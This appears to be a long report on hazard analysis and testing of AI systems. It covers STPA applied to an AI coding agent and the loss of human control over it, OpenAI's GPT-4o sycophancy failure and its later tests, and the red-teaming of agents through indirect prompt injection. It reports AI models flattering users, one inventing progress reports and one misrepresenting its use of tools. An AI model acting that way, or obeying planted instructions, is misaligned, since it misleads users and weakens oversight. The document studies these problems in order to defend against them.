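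Someone also has to check the threats a model suggests. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) notes that there is no agreed point at which a threat analysis is complete, and that practitioners lose time rechecking the material for important omissions. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment to test whether diagrams or advice from a language model help people tell real threats from false ones, and piloted it on 41 students with GPT-3.5. Half of the threats in the test are false, including one in which an outsider submits harmful code to a GitHub repository, which GitHub's branch protection rules would prevent. The experiment measures how well people judge threats already on a list, so a participant could get a perfect score without noticing that the list was incomplete.

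## Hazard analysis of an AI coding agent inside a laboratory

Unlike STRIDE, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses rather than kinds of attack. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and programs give commands meant to keep a system within safe limits. A wrong, late or missing command can lead to harm even when no part of the system has broken.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a company that develops AI models and uses one of them internally as a coding agent. They identified eight hazards, along with about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in what such companies have published about their safeguards. The study shows well how to derive an AI agent's hazards before an accident, but it does not measure how many hazards the methods miss. There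 is also little evidence from other industries that STPA finds more hazards than older methods. In the comparison with the clearest numbers, STPA found 22 hazards and an older method found 21.

### Six losses and eight hazards

The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Engineers give the agent programming tasks, and its changes enter the company's shared code after review. The company monitors the agent automatically, limits its access and has an incident response team. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether people could still lose the ability to restrict, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

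The first step in STPA is to list the losses. Here the stakeholders are the developer and its executives, and their six losses are:

- intellectual property or confidential information
- adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal standing
- human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

All six are losses to the company. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited the analysis to the company because they thought including society would make it too diffuse to produce usable requirements. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. The limit also excludes damage to another company's systems, which would count only if it harmed the developer's finances, reputation or legal standing. An analyst who starts from these losses has little reason to ask who else the agent could hurt.

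Carlucci and colleagues derived eight hazards from these losses. For each hazard, they wrote the usual requirement to avoid it and a second requirement, shortened here, for what must happen if it occurs anyway.

| Hazard | What must happen if it occurs |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Revoke the extra permissions before the agent uses them |
| AI-written output enters the company's code or infrastructure without an effective independent check | Flag the output and stop it spreading until someone verifies it |
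| Automated filters alone decide which critical monitoring data a human sees | Give the human the unfiltered data |
| Safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| The agent works on a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it | Stop the task or supervise it more closely |
| The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
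| The system under evaluation influences its own safety tests, monitoring tools or training data | Set the affected material aside until there is an independent replacement |
| Technical or operational dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or return to an earlier state | Restore the ability to shut down before the agent continues |

### From commands to accidents

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The study's diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The safety team can also shut it down, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent counts as a controller because it writes code and runs commands on the company's computers.

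Each controller also has a picture of the system's current state. An engineer who wrongly believes the agent has finished a task may give an instruction that would have been sensible if it had.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA defines four types of unsafe command, shown here for when the agent writes code.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent writes no code although the engineer has given it a valid task |
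| Wrongly given | The agent writes code that contains a security vulnerability |
| Mistimed | The agent starts before it has the full specification, or continues after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway through replacing a safety check, when it has removed the old check but not yet added the new one |

The first three examples come from the study. The fourth is invented because Carlucci and colleagues left that type blank for all seven commands they examined. Duration hardly applies to a command to shut down an agent, which happens at once, but it does apply to writing code, which takes time.

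Seven commands and four types of unsafe action make a grid of 28 cells. The study's grid has entries in 19 cells, which together describe 22 unsafe actions. One of the nine blank cells is for mistimed commands on the company's computers, such as deleting old data before the agent has finished copying them.

Unlike an ordinary list of harms, STPA's grid can reveal some omissions, because every listed command gets four cells and anyone can ask why one is blank. But the grid has no cells for a command or controller that the analysts left out of the diagram. It also doesn't show when they left out a loss, and they may then judge a harmful command to be safe.

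In the fourth step, analysts work out how an accident could come about. Suppose the safety team needs to shut down an agent that is producing harmful output. STPA directs analysts to four places where this could go wrong:

1. The team has accurate information but makes a bad decision or takes too long. For example, the company's approval procedure may delay the shutdown until it is useless.
2. The team receives wrong or late information, perhaps because an alert is waiting in a queue.
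3. The team makes the right decision, but the command does not reach its target. It may shut down a different copy of the agent.
4. The command arrives, but the system does not return to safety, because other programs have already started using the harmful code.

Delay in human review is a realistic concern. At companies that have published a figure, a human reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and an agent can make many changes in that time.

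Under the first heading, the study includes a controller who sees exactly what the system is doing but whose idea of a threat "does not cover the actual category of harm". The analysis correctly identifies this unlisted harm as a cause of accidents, but the safety team cannot use it to find out which category is missing.

### Missing controllers and gradual change

STPA depends on a good description of the system, and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines that description. Analysts take a document about how people intend to run a system and look for commands that nobody is assigned to give, duties that nobody owns, and controllers that do not coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. Where they could not find who governed something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. This produced the roughly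 50 completeness and consistency items.

For four important tasks, the public record named no responsible person or team:

- keeping the rules on the agent's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. The companies may well have assigned all four tasks internally.

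The sources describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes (restricted environments for running the agent). But they do not identify who writes and updates the rules that these safeguards enforce.

Without such an owner, the rules can loosen one exception at a time. Suppose that over a year engineers propose 40 changes, each giving the agent access to one more internal tool. Each has a good reason and a reviewer approves it, but nobody decides whether the agent should have access to all 40 tools. Code review is the only later check in the published structure, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that it judges individual changes rather than their cumulative effect. Like the Chromium OS reviewers, these reviewers would need context from outside the change, in this case earlier decisions.

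Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to reduce it. Their table of controllers weakens this finding, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap seems to be narrower, in that the sources do not name anyone who can pull back a model already in use.

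Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to find ways that safeguards working as designed can weaken through ordinary use. They divide the work into functions, such as writing, reviewing and monitoring code, and map how each depends on the others. They then consider what happens if several functions vary at once, each within acceptable limits. The study describes four patterns.

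In the first case, the same pressures weaken several safeguards at once. Exceptions to the access rules accumulate, the company removes alerts that have never caught anything, and the volume of code grows faster than the capacity to review it. In the second, the company upgrades the model overnight but leaves its monitoring adjusted to the old one. In the third, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's next change against the agent's own earlier code, tests and documentation. In the fourth, a reviewer who starts with the agent's explanation of its code may check whether the code matches the agent's stated intention, rather than work out independently what the code does.

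FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. The method also assumes that people and programs are trying to do their jobs under imperfect conditions, so it is less suited to an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

### Two control structures for one company

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Analysts have to use judgement when they choose the losses, set the boundary and decide what counts as a controller. They consider this normal for methods of this kind, which record the judgements so that others can challenge them.

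The paper shows how much these choices matter. Carlucci and colleagues simplified its STPA diagram to three controllers to keep the analysis manageable, while their STECA model of the same company has 15, including a human code reviewer. One of the eight hazards is that AI-written output escapes an effective check. But because of the simplification, approving a code change is not one of the seven commands in the grid, so nobody examined the four ways an approval could be unsafe.

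Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in a real company, which would require internal data. They also did not rank the hazards, because they had no figures for how often each arises or how much damage it does. They present the results as a demonstration of the methods and recommend that developers repeat the analysis with their own records.

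The paper also concludes that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would have missed. This is convincing but unsurprising, since a test of a model's capabilities cannot show who is responsible for an access policy. The researchers would have had to apply another hazard analysis method to the same company to find out whether STPA was the best choice.

### How FMEA and HAZOP differ

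Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an obvious candidate for that comparison. It works from the bottom up, with analysts listing a system's components, asking how each could fail and tracing the consequences. For example, one component of the imaginary storage agent looks up when someone last opened a file. If it returns too early a date, the agent may delete a file in active use. Analysts usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to address first.

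A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with deviations from the design, so a team might ask what would happen if the agent deleted more files than intended.

Neither method leads directly to the loss of the other team's backup. Every component worked, and the agent deleted just the kind of file its designers intended it to delete. With STPA, analysts would ask when the command "delete this file" is unsafe, and "when another team relies on it" is a natural answer. But they would probably reach that answer only if someone had listed the other team's loss. If the storage team alone chose the losses, the analysts might find only the four harms the team had already listed.

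Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA because it deals with failures of individual components, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined processes with a clear design intent. They also rejected fault trees, which trace one unwanted outcome back to its causes, because people might lose control of an AI agent gradually, with no single triggering event. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), who originated STPA, argues more broadly that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

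Bottom-up analysis can also take a lot of work. At a hearing recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) said that an FMEA covers many failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that a 1,000-page analysis might shrink to 100 pages if engineers first worked down from the outcomes they wanted to avoid. This supports combining the methods rather than replacing FMEA.

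### Blind trials in the nuclear industry

Analysts can easily see the warning signs of an accident once they know how it happened, so a fair test of a hazard analysis method gives them a system that has had an accident without telling them about it. EPRI, whose members include electricity companies, organised such a test. Thomas describes it in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident.

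The system controlled a pump that sends cooling water into a nuclear reactor. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller regulates the turbine's speed by adjusting a valve. According to *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018), no component failed in the real event, and STPA identified the problem. The analysis included an unsafe command to open the valve further while the turbine was already running too fast. One possible cause was that the signal enabling the controller arrived too late.

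This is a success, but it concerns only one event. Thomas's slides give no results for the other methods. They also list more than a dozen possible causes of the unsafe command without indicating how many were realistic, so they can't be used to estimate precision. An NRC meeting record gives a more cautious account of EPRI's work. EPRI compared six approaches and concluded that no single one was sufficient. The four main approaches were STPA, two forms of FMEA, and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial event.

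It is also unclear how independent the trial was. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) cites EPRI's 2013 report as research independent of STPA's developers. But the NRC's transcript of the hearing on that report lists Thomas among EPRI's representatives, and he later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

The 2021 report describes a larger exercise with 59 staff of the US nuclear regulator. In the workshops, Thomas randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real systems. Both systems had design flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed, but the participants did not know this. Every group found real flaws with STPA, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

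No group used FMEA or looked for problems without a formal method, so the exercise cannot show how much STPA contributed. The participants knew they were looking for design flaws, and the organisers had chosen systems that contained some. The code review experiment by Braz and colleagues showed that telling people what kind of fault to look for can by itself greatly improve detection. The nuclear staff could also ask an STPA expert about the process. The report gives no counts of the flaws each group found, the flaws it missed, or its false alarms.

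The staff liked STPA as a complement to existing reviews, but did not yet understand how much the quality of an analysis depends on the people who do it. They wanted experience on a real project before the regulator relied on STPA in place of other safeguards.

### Similar totals, different hazards

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) give the clearest numbers in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher analysed the system with STPA. A second then used FMEA, working from the same documents without reviewing the first researcher's results.

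| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 21 | 22 |
| Also found by the other method | 13 | 13 |
| Found only by this method | 8 | 9 |

The researchers concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Both analysts rated most of their hazards as severe and took about the same time, although the researchers did not measure the time precisely.

The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21, but only 13 were the same. Together they found 30, so a company that used only STPA would have missed eight of them, and one that used only FMEA would have missed nine. The capture–recapture formula from the STRIDE comparison puts the estimated total at 21 × 22 / 13, or about 35.5, which leaves five or six hazards that neither analyst found. That estimate is probably too low, since both analysts worked from the same description of the system.

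Only one analyst used each method, so some of the difference may reflect what each person happened to notice rather than the method itself. A second analyst using STPA might also have added several hazards. The FMEA analyst had experience with safety-critical systems, whereas the STPA analyst had at most five years' experience in the field, which may have favoured FMEA. The STPA analyst also did the first matching of the two lists, although the FMEA analyst checked it and found one more match. Some STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the counts depend on how finely the analysts divided the hazards.

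The FMEA in this study went well beyond broken parts to include causes such as software defects, missing services and an erroneous specification. A good analyst can evidently apply the method more broadly than its critics suggest, at least to a system with clear components.

Most earlier comparisons had favoured STPA, but Sulaman and colleagues note that its developers took part in the comparisons with bottom-up methods such as FMEA. In one earlier study, researchers applied STPA to a new procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements that the official analysis lacked. In another, STPA found all the causes of accidents that a fault tree had identified for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and others besides. Both studies compared a fresh analysis with an existing one, so a second look with any method might have found something new. In a 2014 review of the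 methods for a Finnish research centre, Teikari also reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed.

The evidence is therefore stronger for adding STPA to an older method than for replacing that method with STPA. To show that STPA itself finds more hazards, researchers would need several teams for each method, equal time for every team, and judges who did not know which method had produced each hazard.

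### Checking predictions against later incidents

The most useful test for AI agents would compare a published list of hazards with the incidents that followed. Carlucci and colleagues did not do this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to develop prompts that help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. It demonstrates the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, not on a record of incidents. The framework covers one simple control structure, and the paper leaves systems with several AI agents for later work.

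Such a test would need strict rules for what counts as a correct prediction. "Safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy" would fit almost any serious incident with an AI agent, so a match would be weak evidence of foresight. A match with a more specific prediction, such as a shutdown command that arrives after other programs have started using harmful code, would be stronger evidence. Researchers would also have to record incidents that match nothing on the list, since those would show what the analysis missed.

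### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA produces long lists even for a simple system, and analysts have begun to use language models to write them. Carlucci and colleagues had a model generate about 250 accident scenarios for their 22 unsafe actions. A separate copy of the model grouped these into 35 general types. The researchers checked the scenarios but warn that using a model can skew which possibilities people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

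*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that addresses one cause of gaps. A language model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. An ordinary program then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe command, and the model must fill every slot or explain why that type does not apply. Under this rule, each of the nine blank cells in the coding-agent study would have needed an explanation.

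The rule guarantees a complete grid only for the commands that the model has listed. Tetteh and colleagues gave five models the same instructions for three systems: an emergency brake, a medical pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Language models, like human analysts, draw different control structures for the same system. Because the program creates four slots for every command, much of the difference between the two averages must come from how many commands each model listed.

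The researchers then applied the tool to itself. A hazard analysis tool can also cause harm, for example if it cites a safety standard that does not exist, or if someone distributes its report before correcting known errors. The researchers derived eight principles for managing the tool from such hazards, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. They added these to 21 principles for writing a good analysis, and tested whether models would arrive at the same principles when they analysed the tool.

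| Models | Analysis principles covered (of 21) | Management principles covered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The prompt already contained all 29 principles, so these figures do not measure whether the models could find them unaided. The models were not simply copying the list, though, because with the same prompt the weaker pair's analyses of the three hardware systems mentioned none of the eight management principles. When that pair analysed the tool without any principles in the prompt, it covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, more than with the full set. The paper reports that repeating the test did not reproduce an earlier result suggesting that a fuller set of principles improved coverage.

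Coverage also depended on how the researchers described the tool. They wrote two descriptions of the same components, one of 66 words and one of 490. The weaker models covered four management principles with the short version and all eight with the long one. This supports Ladkin's point about descriptions, since the short one left out some features that the principles concern.

Specific instructions improved the tool's behavior. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe command, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with the 21 analysis principles. A general list about being helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

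Newer models may produce fuller analyses than these did. A larger problem is that the researchers scored coverage by searching the text for keywords, and no practising safety engineers have judged the results. The 183 unsafe actions that Claude Sonnet 4 listed could include many real dangers that GPT-4o missed, or could describe mostly the same dangers in more detail. Until experts compare the two lists, the longer one is not evidence of a more complete analysis.

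## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm no launch test measured

Even when a hazard analysis lists a harm, someone still has to write a test for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, already discouraged this, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

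OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a second account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How training came to reward flattery

In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

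Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a quarter of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.825 to 0.675. If they carry half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to user ratings would therefore both look safe when tested separately. OpenAI says each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

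### What the four checks measured

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right to experienced staff who talked with it | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
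| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on people with bad intentions, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants encouragement. OpenAI also had tests for deception and false statements, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch. It reserved organised red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products.

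The user trial had a different problem because the harm improved the score, whereas a test oracle that ignores a harm leaves the score unchanged. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, and in 50 of them they describe a bad plan. In those 50, the old model questions the plan and gets 10 thumbs-up, while the new one praises it and gets 40. If nothing else changes, the fault raises the approval rate by three percentage points. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The trial also could not independently check the training, since both relied on what users liked.

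Sycophancy was, strictly speaking, a listed harm, because the Model Spec prohibited it. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, though that work had not yet reached the launch process. But no launch test covered sycophancy. Someone could have found this gap by listing each rule in the Model Spec beside the launch test that covered it.

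According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so OpenAI would not have had to invent one. They also quote Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had tested how an earlier model responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders. She said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### Testers' impressions against the measured results

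The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, the testers had already identified the problem and lacked only a measurement of it.

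OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from the trial, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite its testers' warnings is defensible. A few employees may dislike a new tone because they are used to the old one, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users with very different tastes. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders cannot estimate how often their warnings are right. It is also doubtful that testers catch most bad updates. Hands-on testing had not stopped the late-March version that OpenAI restored after the withdrawal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also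 considered too sycophantic.

Even specialists disagree about what a good response looks like. OpenAI later had clinicians judge whether responses to people in distress were desirable. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

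But because flattery can raise ratings, the trial's good result was no reason to think the testers were wrong about this particular fault.

Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault that the metrics cannot detect, and that testers object to 60% of these and to 20% of sound updates. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 30 faulty ones and 190 sound ones. An update that drew an objection would have about a 14% chance of a serious fault, up from 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an objection can deserve attention even if most objections are false alarms. Cancelling every update that made a tester uneasy would be wasteful, but a delay of a few days to find out what the tester noticed would usually be worthwhile.

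A few days would probably have been enough to test for this harm. A tester could have described some bad plans to the model and counted how often it praised them. Once the update was public, a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI has since sided more with the testers. In its post of 2 May, it promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an impression and the user trial looked good. It also planned an extra round of testing with volunteers before some releases.

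### What OpenAI added to its launch tests

OpenAI also promised in May to make sycophancy tests part of the launch process. It published results that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

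OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. As with the user ratings in April, a model can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the immediate improvement but warns that such training may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The results from real conversations are reassuring only if the scoring also catches subtle flattery. OpenAI's later reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant give no sycophancy score, so readers cannot tell from them whether the improvement lasted.

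Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and the count does not show how far ChatGPT caused them.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added two categories to the standard tests it runs before each launch: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm. The table shows the share of responses in the new categories that complied with OpenAI's policies. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the later ones from its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*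 (2026).

| Model | Date | Type of test | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | 15 August 2025 | Fixed conversations | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 Instant, updated | 3 October 2025 | Fixed conversations | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | Simulated users | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Simulated users | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 4 May 2026 | Simulated users | 99.9% | 96.3% |

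OpenAI calculated the August scores later, because the tests did not exist when it released that version. At the time, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That may well be true, but the figure did not show how many difficult cases the new model still handled badly.

The jump in test scores between August and October exaggerates the improvement that users saw. OpenAI built the tests around conversations in which its existing models did badly, so the August version was bound to score low. The failure rate on these tests fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimates that it fell by 65% and about 80%, respectively, in real conversations.

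In November 2025, GPT-5.1 became the first new model to undergo the expanded tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Instant version did slightly worse than its predecessor in both new categories. A trial with real users also gave weak evidence that it was worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would investigate further.

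User trials are a poor way to settle such doubts. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to reveal a modest change in how the model responds to them.

For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations in these categories with simulated users who react to what the model writes, since some problems appear only in long exchanges. It also ran the new tests on older models. GPT-5.1 Instant, which was already in use, complied in only 83.2% of its responses on mental health. But the scores are not precise enough to rank the newest models. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.5% on mental health in March and 100% when OpenAI tested it again for the May report.

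OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) divides the category further, with separate tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. Astra did better on those tests than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A longer list or a wider search

These additions mostly made the list longer. OpenAI added sycophancy after the April update, and the two mental health categories after reports of users in crisis. The new tests can prevent the same harms from recurring, which matters a great deal with so many users, but they do little to reveal new kinds of harm.

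The next complaint was almost the opposite of the first. Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken* describes reports that people cancelled subscriptions because GPT-5.2 kept telling them to take a breath and assuming they were upset. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks were unlikely to show such problems, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100% on the simulated mental health conversations. A test that counts only unsafe responses cannot lower a model's score for treating an ordinary question as a crisis.

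Two of OpenAI's later projects widen the search. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Nobody told the models which faults to expect. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

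This method finds faults only after release, and it would detect sycophancy poorly because flattery tends to improve people's mood at first. The method might have caught the annoyance with GPT-5.2 much sooner.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to look for new kinds of misbehaviour before launch. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement, which an automated auditor then examined. In a retrospective test, the auditor would have caught GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is evidence from only one fault, and a fairly common one. Researchers can test such auditors more systematically on models with deliberately planted flaws.

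The method also predicts how common known faults will be. It correctly predicted whether 12 of the 13 faults whose frequency changed substantially would become more or less common, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right about 7. Its worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It is unlikely to find very rare harms, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

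Conversations replayed in April 2025 would have contained plenty of flattery, and an auditor given the Model Spec would probably have flagged it. Emotional reliance is harder to find this way because it can build up over weeks, and the method replaces only one response in each conversation.

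## Red-teaming AI agents: Microsoft's revised list of failures and a public competition

OpenAI's replayed conversations show how a new model responds to ordinary users. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system cause harm so that its developers learn of failures before others do.

Microsoft spent a year attacking AI agents that were already in use, then added seven categories to its list of ways that agents fail. Participants in a public competition in 2025 caused more than 60,000 policy violations, but these could not add to the list of harms because the organisers had chosen all 44 targets in advance. Success rates from such a competition measure how easily attackers can break the listed policies, and a new kind of failure is recorded only if someone revises the list.

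### How an exercise runs

Before an exercise starts, the testers and the system's owner agree on what the testers may attack, what they can see and change, and what they are trying to achieve. During the exercise the testers record what they did and how the agent responded, and afterwards they classify what they found. For the imaginary storage agent, the plan might look like this:

- Scope: a copy of the agent and a test storage account, but not the company's sign-in system.
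- Access: testers can upload files and read the agent's log, but cannot change its code.
- Goal: make the agent delete a file under legal hold.
- Record: every uploaded file, every command the agent ran, the model version, and how often an attack works when repeated.
- Classification: the harm, its severity and the weakness that allowed it.

The goal in this plan is a listed harm, so testers know in advance what counts as a success. They can count successes and compare one version of the agent with the next. In an open-ended exercise, testers might be told to find anything the agent can do that its owner, or anyone else, would regret. They then have to judge each result as they see it. They may notice that the agent deleted another team's backup, but they cannot easily turn their findings into a rate, because nobody has defined a failed attempt.

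An unlisted harm that a tester finds can still get lost in reporting. If the report form offers only the storage team's four harms, a tester who sees the agent delete a backup may file it under "loss of data in active use" or leave it out. An "other" box helps if someone reads the entries.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early exercise that combined both approaches. CAISI staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings such as an office and a bank. They tried to hijack the agent, which means getting it to obey instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, file or website it reads. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

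CAISI first added tests for three harms that AgentDojo didn't cover: running an untrusted program, stealing a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often complied. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to develop new attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on tasks the team had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. A developer who had tested only with the existing attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

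### Microsoft's list of 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its first list of agent failures, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), in April 2025. It contains 27 failure modes, 16 for security and 11 for safety. Safety failures harm users or society, for example when a scheduling agent favours staff in one country. The team considered ten of the 27 unique to agents. The rest also occur in other AI systems but matter more when a model can act.

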